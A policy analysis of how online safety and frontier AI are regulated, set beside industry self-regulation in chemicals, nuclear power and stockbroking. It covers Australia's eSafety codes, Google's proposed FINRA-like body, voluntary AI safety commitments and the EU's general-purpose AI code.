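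In April 2022 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, asked six associations for codes on the worst material, including child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. They submitted drafts in November. In February 2023 Inman Grant told them that the drafts would probably fail, and published her reasons. According to *eSafety Commissioner rejects industry draft online safety codes* (Ray, 2023), ChildFund, a children's charity, had thought the drafts would reduce the protection children already had.

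The associations resubmitted all eight codes at the end of March, with what Inman Grant called "significant amendments". On 31 May she accepted five of them and postponed a decision on the code for search engines. She refused the other two, one covering email, messaging, games and dating services and the other covering websites, apps and file storage.

The main dispute over storage was about detecting known images of child abuse. Specialist organisations verify such images and give each a digital fingerprint, which software can compare with the files on a service. The draft did not require storage services such as iCloud and Google Drive to run this comparison. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on that code quotes the associations as unable to agree "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied that fingerprint matching does not review the content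 of files and that several storage services already used it. It also objected to a clause that excused a service from enforcing its own rules if it considered itself unable to review reported files. A company could have relied on that clause indefinitely by never changing the design of its service.

eSafety then wrote two standards itself. It published drafts in November 2023, received 51 written submissions, and held one meeting with industry and another with civil society groups and academics. The final texts require higher-risk services to detect and remove known abuse and terrorist material where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. According to eSafety's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) on the messaging standard, no provider has to weaken its encryption or build a new way to decrypt messages. This met part of the privacy objection, so the associations lost the argument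 over storage but still got a limit that mattered to them.

| Rules | Registered | In force | Time since the April 2022 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five industry codes | June 2023 | December 2023 | 20 months |
| Search engine code | September 2023 | March 2024 | 23 months |
| Two eSafety standards | June 2024 | December 2024 | 32 months |

Refusing the two codes delayed the duties on messaging and storage by a year, and a regulator in a hurry might accept a weak code to avoid such a delay.

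### How the Australian codes treat AI chatbots

The search code shows the advantage of rules that officials and companies can revise quickly. Microsoft and Google began adding generative AI to their search engines in early 2023, while the associations were still drafting. eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) records that the regulator held the code back because the draft did not account for this change. The associations sent a revised version in July and another in August, and eSafety registered the code in September, 15 weeks after holding it back.

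In July 2024 eSafety asked for a second set of codes, to protect children from pornography and other material that is legal for adults. It registered three in June 2025 and demanded further commitments on the other six before accepting them in September. Those six, in force since March 2026, cover companion chatbots, which act as a user's friend or romantic partner. According to eSafety (2026), providers must either stop these chatbots from producing sexually explicit material or check users' ages. They must also supply crisis and mental health information. A company faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million if it breaches a direction to comply, so it usually gets a warning before it can lose much money.

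These codes partly record what large companies already did. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* describes the measures as good practice at many major services, which the codes extend to everyone else. This could create an entry barrier, since the added cost falls on firms that do not yet comply. But those firms include makers of companion apps that children could use freely, and eSafety had heard of ten-year-olds spending up to five hours a day on them. The public would want a rule to cost such firms more than it costs Google.

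Australia's Parliament has since gone beyond the codes by passing a Digital Duty of Care on 25 November 2026. The law requires online services, including AI services, to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The maximum fine is 5% of global annual revenue, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). The lower house amended the bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy with children and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

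### Whether the backstop changed the drafts

The Australian associations strengthened their drafts after the regulator said it would refuse them, and it then accepted five of the eight. In Europe, the platforms strengthened their code in 2022 as the DSA approached, then cut their commitments in 2025 when the DSA would apply to them. A legal backstop can therefore strengthen or weaken a code, depending on whom it binds. An Australian company that holds out for a weak code gets a standard written by the regulator. A European platform must undergo an annual audit of each measure it signs, but only has to defend its alternatives to those it doesn't, so its safest course is to sign little. Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid works only if companies that refuse to cooperate face tougher enforcement.

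The difference in subject also weakens the comparison. Child abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, while most disinformation is lawful, and few European politicians would want to make fact-checking compulsory. The hate speech code is a closer comparison because it came under the DSA at about the same time as the disinformation code. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* called it paradoxical that platforms volunteered for the hate speech code while abandoning fact-checking. The most likely explanation is cost. The DSA already obliges platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, so the hate speech code added little, but no law requires them to pay fact-checkers.

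The European code took four months to write, but nobody could audit it until almost seven years later. The first Australian codes took longer to write, at 20 months, but were enforceable from the day they took effect.

### The objection about lawful speech

Some critics fear the regulator's influence more than the companies'. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argued in response to the 2018 code that the Commission had encouraged platforms to follow the "implicit wishes of public authorities" to avoid harsher regulation. Officials need a legal basis that a court can examine to order the removal of a lawful post, but a platform can remove it under its own terms of use without anyone having to defend the decision in public. This is close to the reverse of capture, because the government is pressuring the companies, but it also undermines a rule's legitimacy.

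The objection applies more to the hate speech code than to the disinformation code. Most of the disinformation code concerns advertising, labels, fact-checking and data, and little of it calls for removing posts. The hate speech code sets a deadline for reviewing reports, and monitoring groups tested whether platforms took down posts that the groups thought illegal. They did not sample removed posts to see how many were lawful, so the published rates could not have shown excessive removal. The DSA has since given users some protection, including a right to the platform's reasons and a way to appeal.

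Australia's second set of codes deliberately restricts lawful material, which eSafety calls "lawful but awful". The restrictions are meant for children, but adults may have to prove their age to see the material. The codes include principles on free expression and privacy, and the associations ran a public consultation on their drafts. Even so, the Senate opened an inquiry into the search code in August 2025, two months after eSafety registered it.

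The standards went through a more accountable procedure. eSafety had to publish its own drafts, explain in writing how they were compatible with human rights, and submit them to Parliament, which could strike them down. The 2026 duty of care was more accountable still, because elected members debated and amended it. In *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee considered which health, religious and public-interest material the law should exempt, and whether researchers should have access to the platforms' data.

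## Industry bodies that police their own members, and the proposal for one in AI

The online platforms wrote codes but did not police each other. Some industries go further and create a body that inspects its members and may punish them. In June 2026 Google proposed one for frontier AI, and within weeks the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Three older American bodies, in chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking, were backed by very different penalties.

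### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The main trade association of American chemical companies launched its Responsible Care program in 1989, five years after a gas leak from a plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. According to Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, associations write them only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or unsafe. The chemical association's members had to adopt codes of management practice on subjects such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. They reported their own progress, and the association had no outside inspectors or explicit penalties for members that fell short.

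King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the chemical industry's Responsible Care program using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. After the program began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

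Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that also affected their emissions. To try to account for this, later research compared members' plants with otherwise similar ones and found no reduction in pollution. In several of its tests, members' plants did 7% to 9% worse than the others on toxicity-weighted air pollution.

*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the problems behind such results. Heavy polluters gain the most from a scheme that improves their image, so they are keen to join. Members can neglect the code and keep the benefit, and companies that don't join still share in the industry's better reputation. Penalties seem to help keep heavy polluters from joining. Lenox and Nash (2003) found that Responsible Care had attracted the more polluting chemical companies, whereas a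 forestry code whose trade association expelled members had attracted cleaner ones.

Responsible Care did help the chemical industry. An accident at one company tends to lower other companies' share prices, and Barnett and King found that this effect weakened after the scheme began. Member companies therefore got some protection for their reputations without cutting pollution faster than their competitors. Brown and Piroska feared a similar effect from sandboxes, which could make products look safer than they are.

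The association later tightened the scheme. Its representative Terry Yosie told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks.

### The nuclear institute: peer review with a regulator behind it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could finish the whole industry. They also had a direct financial stake in each other's safety, because American law makes every reactor owner contribute to compensation for a major accident at any reactor.

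INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years to watch the staff at work and grade the plant's performance. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies. The plant's chief executive receives the report in private, but INPO also tells the other chief executives which plants did well and which did badly. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

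These pressures did not always work. INPO spent years urging the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sharply criticised the company's management, and the company's top executives left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the commission, which he compared to a gorilla in the closet.

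Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after the accident, but the commission also tightened its rules in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Outsiders cannot settle the question from INPO's reports because the reports are confidential. A campaign group sued for copies held by the commission, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with INPO's inspectors, but it also means the public has to rely on the commission's separate inspections to know whether a plant is safe.

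### FINRA: a private body with legal powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates about 3,300 American brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. It can investigate members, fine them and exclude them from the market. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that most brokers cannot practically do business without belonging to it. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

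The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, approves FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. The SEC originally had less control over FINRA's predecessor. According to the Cato Institute, Congress widened the SEC's authority in 1975, after gaps had appeared between what self-regulators did and what the market needed.

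The best-known evidence on FINRA's record is a 2019 study by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, which covered every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. The study's count of misconduct includes customer complaints that firms settled, perhaps only to avoid legal costs. Even so, an adviser with a bad record could often keep working under FINRA's supervision.

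Critics also objected that brokers could have complaints erased from their public records. Lawyers for investors found that arbitrators approved about nine in ten such requests in cases that had settled.

Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, replied in a 2017 speech that FINRA had barred more than 500 people from the industry the year before, and he promised tougher treatment of brokers with bad records. FINRA has since tightened the procedure for erasing complaints and adopted a rule that can require firms with a long history of misconduct to set money aside to protect customers who later win claims against them. But Cook has not become a critic of self-regulation, and in 2026 InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'* quoted him calling for "more industry voice" in regulation.

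None of this shows that a government agency would have done better. The SEC once regulated some brokers directly, but Congress ended that arrangement in 1983 and required them to join a self-regulatory body. FINRA also looks worse than INPO partly because more people can check it. The economists found the repeat offenders in records that FINRA publishes.

### Google's proposal

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) cites FINRA among its models for a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Companies would have to join once they had developed a frontier model. Google suggests initially defining a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^26 calculations, although it considers this a poor measure of risk. The FARO or a government standards agency would then replace this threshold with a test of what a model can do, such as helping someone carry out a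 cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

Industry would fund the FARO, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department would supervise it. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not say which group should have the majority.

At first, each company would write and publish its own safety framework, setting out the risks it watches for and how it would respond to each. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed this framework and tested the model properly. Once a year, an outside audit firm would check whether the company had followed its own procedures. Technical standards and audits of the models themselves would come later.

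Google also wants protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, a company could correct problems before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the report. Google does not specify a penalty for a false attestation or a failed audit.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Google's FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Penalty from the body itself** | None explicit | Poor grades, pressure from peers, dearer insurance | Fines, suspension, exclusion | Not specified |
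| **Government role** | Separate pollution laws | The nuclear commission can close a plant | The SEC can change rules and reverse decisions | An agency would supervise, with a final veto |
| **What outsiders can see** | Emissions data required by law | Very little of its reports | Disciplinary records | Companies' frameworks, but not the audits |

In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published a version with more outside testing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that a board of independent technical experts would review the models, and that the body would develop its tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott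 Bessent had helped draft a plan for a similar body under the SEC.

### The case for an industry body

Thomas (2026), who had proposed a self-regulatory body for AI in April, before Google did, makes the fullest case for one in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. He argues that government agencies cannot keep up with the technology or pay for the people who understand it. By his estimate, a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let civil servants earn but an industry-funded body could pay. Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and procedure, but Thomas points out that it never has, though it has repeatedly given self-regulators that freedom.

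Officials also support the argument from speed. Michael Selig, who chairs the agency that regulates futures trading, told FINRA that modern markets are too complex and fast-moving for government agencies to oversee alone (*Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes a similar point about AI, a year after the outlet published a case for abolishing FINRA as opaque and unaccountable.

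FINRA's record gives less support for the claim about speed. It published a draft of its rule on firms with long histories of misconduct in May 2019, and the rule took effect in January 2022, after public comments and approval by the SEC. That took 32 months, about as long as the Environmental Protection Agency rules that Coglianese studied. Removing public comment and SEC approval would save time, but they are the main protection against capture, and the courts may insist on some of these steps. The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private body, and in 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper in which the law professor Kevin Frazier asks whether an AI version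 would survive the same objection.

The case for expertise is stronger. Frazier thinks existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of the most capable models or judging how companies respond to them. A body that hires its own engineers would depend less on what companies choose to tell it, which would reduce information capture. But those engineers may expect to return to the companies, and Thomas would let companies lend their staff to the committees that draft the rules.

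Thomas accepts that capture is a danger and proposes several safeguards:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- Member companies would elect their governors jointly, so that no company had a seat of its own.
- The supervising agency, rather than the members, would decide which companies must join.
- If the body failed to produce an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one itself.

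The last of these is close to the power that Australia's eSafety Commissioner used against the draft codes on messaging and storage.

### The case against

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, drew the opposite lesson from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts that a self-regulatory body could do part of the work, but only a small part. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. In *Fear Itself*, Elizabeth Wilkins (2026), the institute's president, argues that companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors. She wants workers and civil society to take part in public oversight instead.

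Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US communications regulator under President Obama, also argued in September that industry self-regulation is not enough. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he writes that policy must ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. He similarly complained that the White House's 2026 AI accord leaves companies to define their own oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

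These objections apply to some versions of the plan more than others. A body whose rules a public agency can reject is a form of co-regulation, not pure self-regulation. But in the first stage of Google's plan, companies would write their own frameworks, attest to their own compliance and see audit findings before anyone else. That stage could last a long time, since it ends only when substantive standards exist.

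Google would also limit the FARO to cybersecurity and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It thinks ordinary uses of AI, such as chatbots, need no new regulatory regime, though it supports some specific new laws, including one to protect children. An article in Tech Policy Press objects that this lets Google help define what counts as an AI problem. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed thought this kind of agenda-setting was industry's most important channel of influence.

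### What other developers asked for

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five large developers. Microsoft's dates from 2023, so it is the least likely of the five to reflect what the company wants now.

| Company | Check before a model's release | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency could test frontier models and block those that pose a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, assigned at random |
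| OpenAI | The government's existing testing centre would grow, with no position on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require |
| Google | Companies would attest to the FARO | Annual audits by established firms, at first of procedure only |
| Microsoft | A new regulator would license models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of the licence |
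| Meta | None, but the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training | None mentioned |

The range of positions is evidence against the idea that large AI companies share one plan for regulation. Microsoft's licence could most easily become an entry barrier, because nobody could train or release a model without the regulator's permission. Meta's position would suit a company that wants no delay, and a critic could call it corrosive. Anthropic asked for the strongest power over itself, although asking commits it to little until a legislature acts.

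Anthropic's request for random assignment of auditors addresses a weakness in Google's plan. An auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a remedy with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

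The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole result. Inspectors could also remeasure a chimney's smoke and get a definite answer, which is much harder to do with the safety of an AI model.

### How well the analogy holds

FINRA has thousands of members, but only a handful of companies would belong to a FARO at first. If five companies shared its costs equally, each would supply a fifth of the budget. Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which could spread the cost across all their customers. But Google and Microsoft sell computing power as well as developing models, so they would still be among the largest payers.

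Having few members also weakens an industry body's harshest penalty, expulsion. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, but excluding a leading AI developer would take away a product that millions of people use. The threat would be hard to believe, as it is when a regulator's only penalty is taking a television station off the air. Thomas therefore suggests that the industry body use lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and leave large fines and suspending models to the supervising agency.

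The nuclear industry also had few members, and its peer pressure worked partly because the companies had so much to lose from each other's accidents. *Wall Street as Community of Fate* proposes creating the same shared interest in finance by making firms collectively responsible for preventing crises. AI companies already have some of this shared interest, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all. But the nuclear companies could share safety information freely because they mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, whereas AI companies compete directly. Thomas expects the competition to help, because each company will want the others under scrutiny, but he also thinks they would need an exemption from antitrust law to cooperate on safety.

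A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure whether a frontier model is safe. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, that test results often come without uncertainty estimates, and that a certificate can go out of date when a system changes. They would certify a company's processes and monitor it continuously rather than certify a model once. They would also use no industry money to write the standards and have companies pay only for shared testing tools, to avoid the conflict of interest that credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own products.

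Checking processes is a reasonable start, but Responsible Care's codes also dealt with management processes. King and Lenox could show that the codes weren't working only because a separate law made factories report their emissions. AI has no equivalent of those emissions reports. Reports of serious incidents come closest, but if they went only to the FARO, outsiders couldn't check its work, just as they can't check INPO's.

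INPO can inspect a reactor every two years because the reactor changes little in between, but an AI company may release several models between annual audits. Under Google's plan, the FARO would rely mainly on the company's own attestation for each model.

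## The voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024

The safety frameworks that Google wants an industry body to check began as promises. In 2023 a group of AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. In 2024 many of the same companies promised the British and South Korean governments that every company would publish its own framework for managing severe risks. Neither set of promises carried a legal penalty. Some people see them as a first draft of later law, and others as a substitute for it.

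### Eight promises to the White House

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Less than three months later, on 21 July, Biden announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection, had agreed to the commitments. According to the announcement, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the administration had consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments before announcing them to the American public. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in July to discuss AI's risks, but the announcement describes no role for them in the agreement.

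The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They also committed to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and study harms to society. They promised to build AI that helped with problems such as cancer and climate change as well, which they presumably already planned to do.

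Most of the commitments were loosely worded. In the full text, published by the White House as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies "commit generally" to empowering their safety teams and agree to "work toward" sharing information. They accepted no deadlines. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some promises involved outside oversight but nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims and could in principle cover a broken promise, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "work toward" a goal.

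Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, including GPT-4. Companies could go on selling every existing product, and a company that stayed behind the leaders might never release a model the promises covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This is the only revision outsiders can see, and it made the promises stricter. The White House published no earlier drafts, so nobody outside the talks can tell what the companies resisted or removed. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

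### What the companies disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each question where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

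OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangers | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
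| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score is misleading because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight that do averaged 84%. The score for protecting model weights is 17% in the paper's summary, which counts the software company Palantir as zero, but the detailed table gives Palantir full marks. Protecting weights is the weakest commitment either way.

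These scores measure openness more than compliance. The companies had promised to publish information only under the reporting commitment, but a company with excellent security scored zero if it had not described that security publicly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and that describing security in full could help thieves. They scored vague promises generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

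The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's businesses better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let its AI safety institute test their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment.

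### The Seoul deadline

The second set of promises was easier to check. On 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the White House's and included Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The companies also reaffirmed the eight White House promises.

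The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", a company that could not keep risks below its thresholds would not develop or release the model. Each company could choose its own thresholds, and Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had no common definition of them. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

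According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, ten of the original 16 had published a framework by March 2025, although xAI's was a draft. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found nothing from Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu or the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

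The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also judged the content and was harsher. It found that ten of the 16 companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published something. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

Four more companies signed later, and two of them published frameworks. Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in late 2025, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments set no consequence for missing the deadline.

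### How the frameworks changed

A framework also has to commit a company to something. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when a young field is judged by the standards of much older ones. But companies could have promised far more without inventing anything, since one that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

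Some companies weakened their frameworks within a year. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's revised framework let the company justify releasing a model because it added little risk compared with competitors' models. The revision also replaced the names of the internal councils that oversee safety decisions with a general phrase. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If the companies gave none, both broke the promise they made in Seoul to explain their revisions.

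In 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally and published a long account of its reasons. The account satisfied the promise to be open about changes, but the removal is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop or release a model whose risks exceed the thresholds. That promise had no exception for what competitors do.

By July 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its reviewers described the changes as a "moving goalpost". The index graded companies' frameworks from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral.

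Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. The argument for this is reasonable, since a company that pauses alone loses customers while its competitors may release equally dangerous models. But if every company will pause only when the others do, no company has to pause first. A law that binds them all at once would remove this problem. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly concluded from the index that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

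### Whether the promises replaced law

Voluntary commitments may displace legislation because a government with promises to announce feels less pressure to legislate, and companies can cite the same promises as proof that a law is unnecessary. The most suggestive evidence comes from Britain. At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. A month later, Computer Weekly asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Britain still has no statute on frontier AI, and *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes another set of voluntary principles from December 2026.

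Congress has not passed a frontier AI law either, and in September 2026 the White House obtained another voluntary accord from the developers. But the administration that negotiated the first promises called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations covered the same issues. In *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), the law firm DWT expected the promises to provide some accountability in the meantime and perhaps a framework for later rules.

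Three months after the first announcement, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the voluntary commitments remained in place. The change of president explains the loss of this binding requirement better than the companies' commitments do.

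The other reading is that the promises set practices that law could later require. Some of them do reappear in binding rules, or in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act:

| Promise | Where it reappears | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | California's 2025 frontier AI law and the EU code | California can fine a company up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework. Companies that sign the EU code must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. |
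| Set thresholds for severe risk (Seoul) | The same two texts | The EU code requires measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. |
| Give reasons for changing the framework (Seoul) | California's law | Companies must publish a justification within 30 days of a major change. |
| Do not develop or release a model above the thresholds (Seoul) | The EU code | Companies proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. California has no such rule, but companies must follow their own frameworks. |
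| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | The EU's AI Act | Marking is a legal duty. |

The dates fit this reading best for safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The Seoul commitments extended the practice to other companies in May 2024, and the EU code and California's law followed in 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) prints passages from the code and the law beside the companies' policies, and they are clearly similar.

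Similar wording does not always mean that one text came from the other. The European Commission proposed labels for deepfakes in 2021, two years before the White House commitments, so the AI Act would probably have dealt with AI-generated content even without them.

If company frameworks did become the template for law, that is the kind of agenda-setting Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. California's law requires each company to follow a framework that the company writes itself. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vaguer one, much as LinkedIn cut its promises under the disinformation code when audits approached. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the existing frameworks are more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding them to account. The voluntary promises may therefore have made a binding law easier to pass but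 also less strict.

On present evidence, the promises helped lead to legislation in California and, to a lesser extent, in Europe, where legislators were already working on the AI Act. They may have displaced legislation in Britain and the US Congress, but this is unproven. Showing this would require a specific bill or regulation that had a realistic chance of passing but stalled after the companies made their promises, along with records of officials or legislators citing the promises as their reason. Congress's inaction alone is weak evidence, since it has also failed for years to pass a national privacy law.

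Showing capture would also require evidence that the companies made the promises to avoid regulation and that the public was worse off as a result. Such evidence, if it exists, is most likely to be in the British government's records of its dealings with the companies between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, when it accepted new promises before the companies had kept the old ones.

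## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could break them without facing a fine. In July 2025 the EU offered many of the same companies a code of practice on similar subjects, backed by the AI Act. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it still has to meet the duties in the Act that the code explains. The process also left better evidence than the White House talks of 2023, because the EU published three drafts that outsiders can compare with the final text.

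### What the Act requires and what the code adds

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on it. Under the AI Act, a company that provides such a model in the EU must document how it made the model and give companies that build on it the information they need. It must also adopt a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts most open models from the documentation requirements.

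Providers of the most capable models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", a danger of large-scale harm to public safety, fundamental rights or society, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These duties are as general as those on high-risk systems, for which CEN and CENELEC were late with standards. The code fills in the details until standards for general-purpose models exist. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, and its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

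A company that signs can point to the code to show how it meets its duties. Signing does not make it immune from enforcement, because the code lacks the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. But officials can focus on whether the company does what the code describes, and they take its commitments into account when setting a fine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

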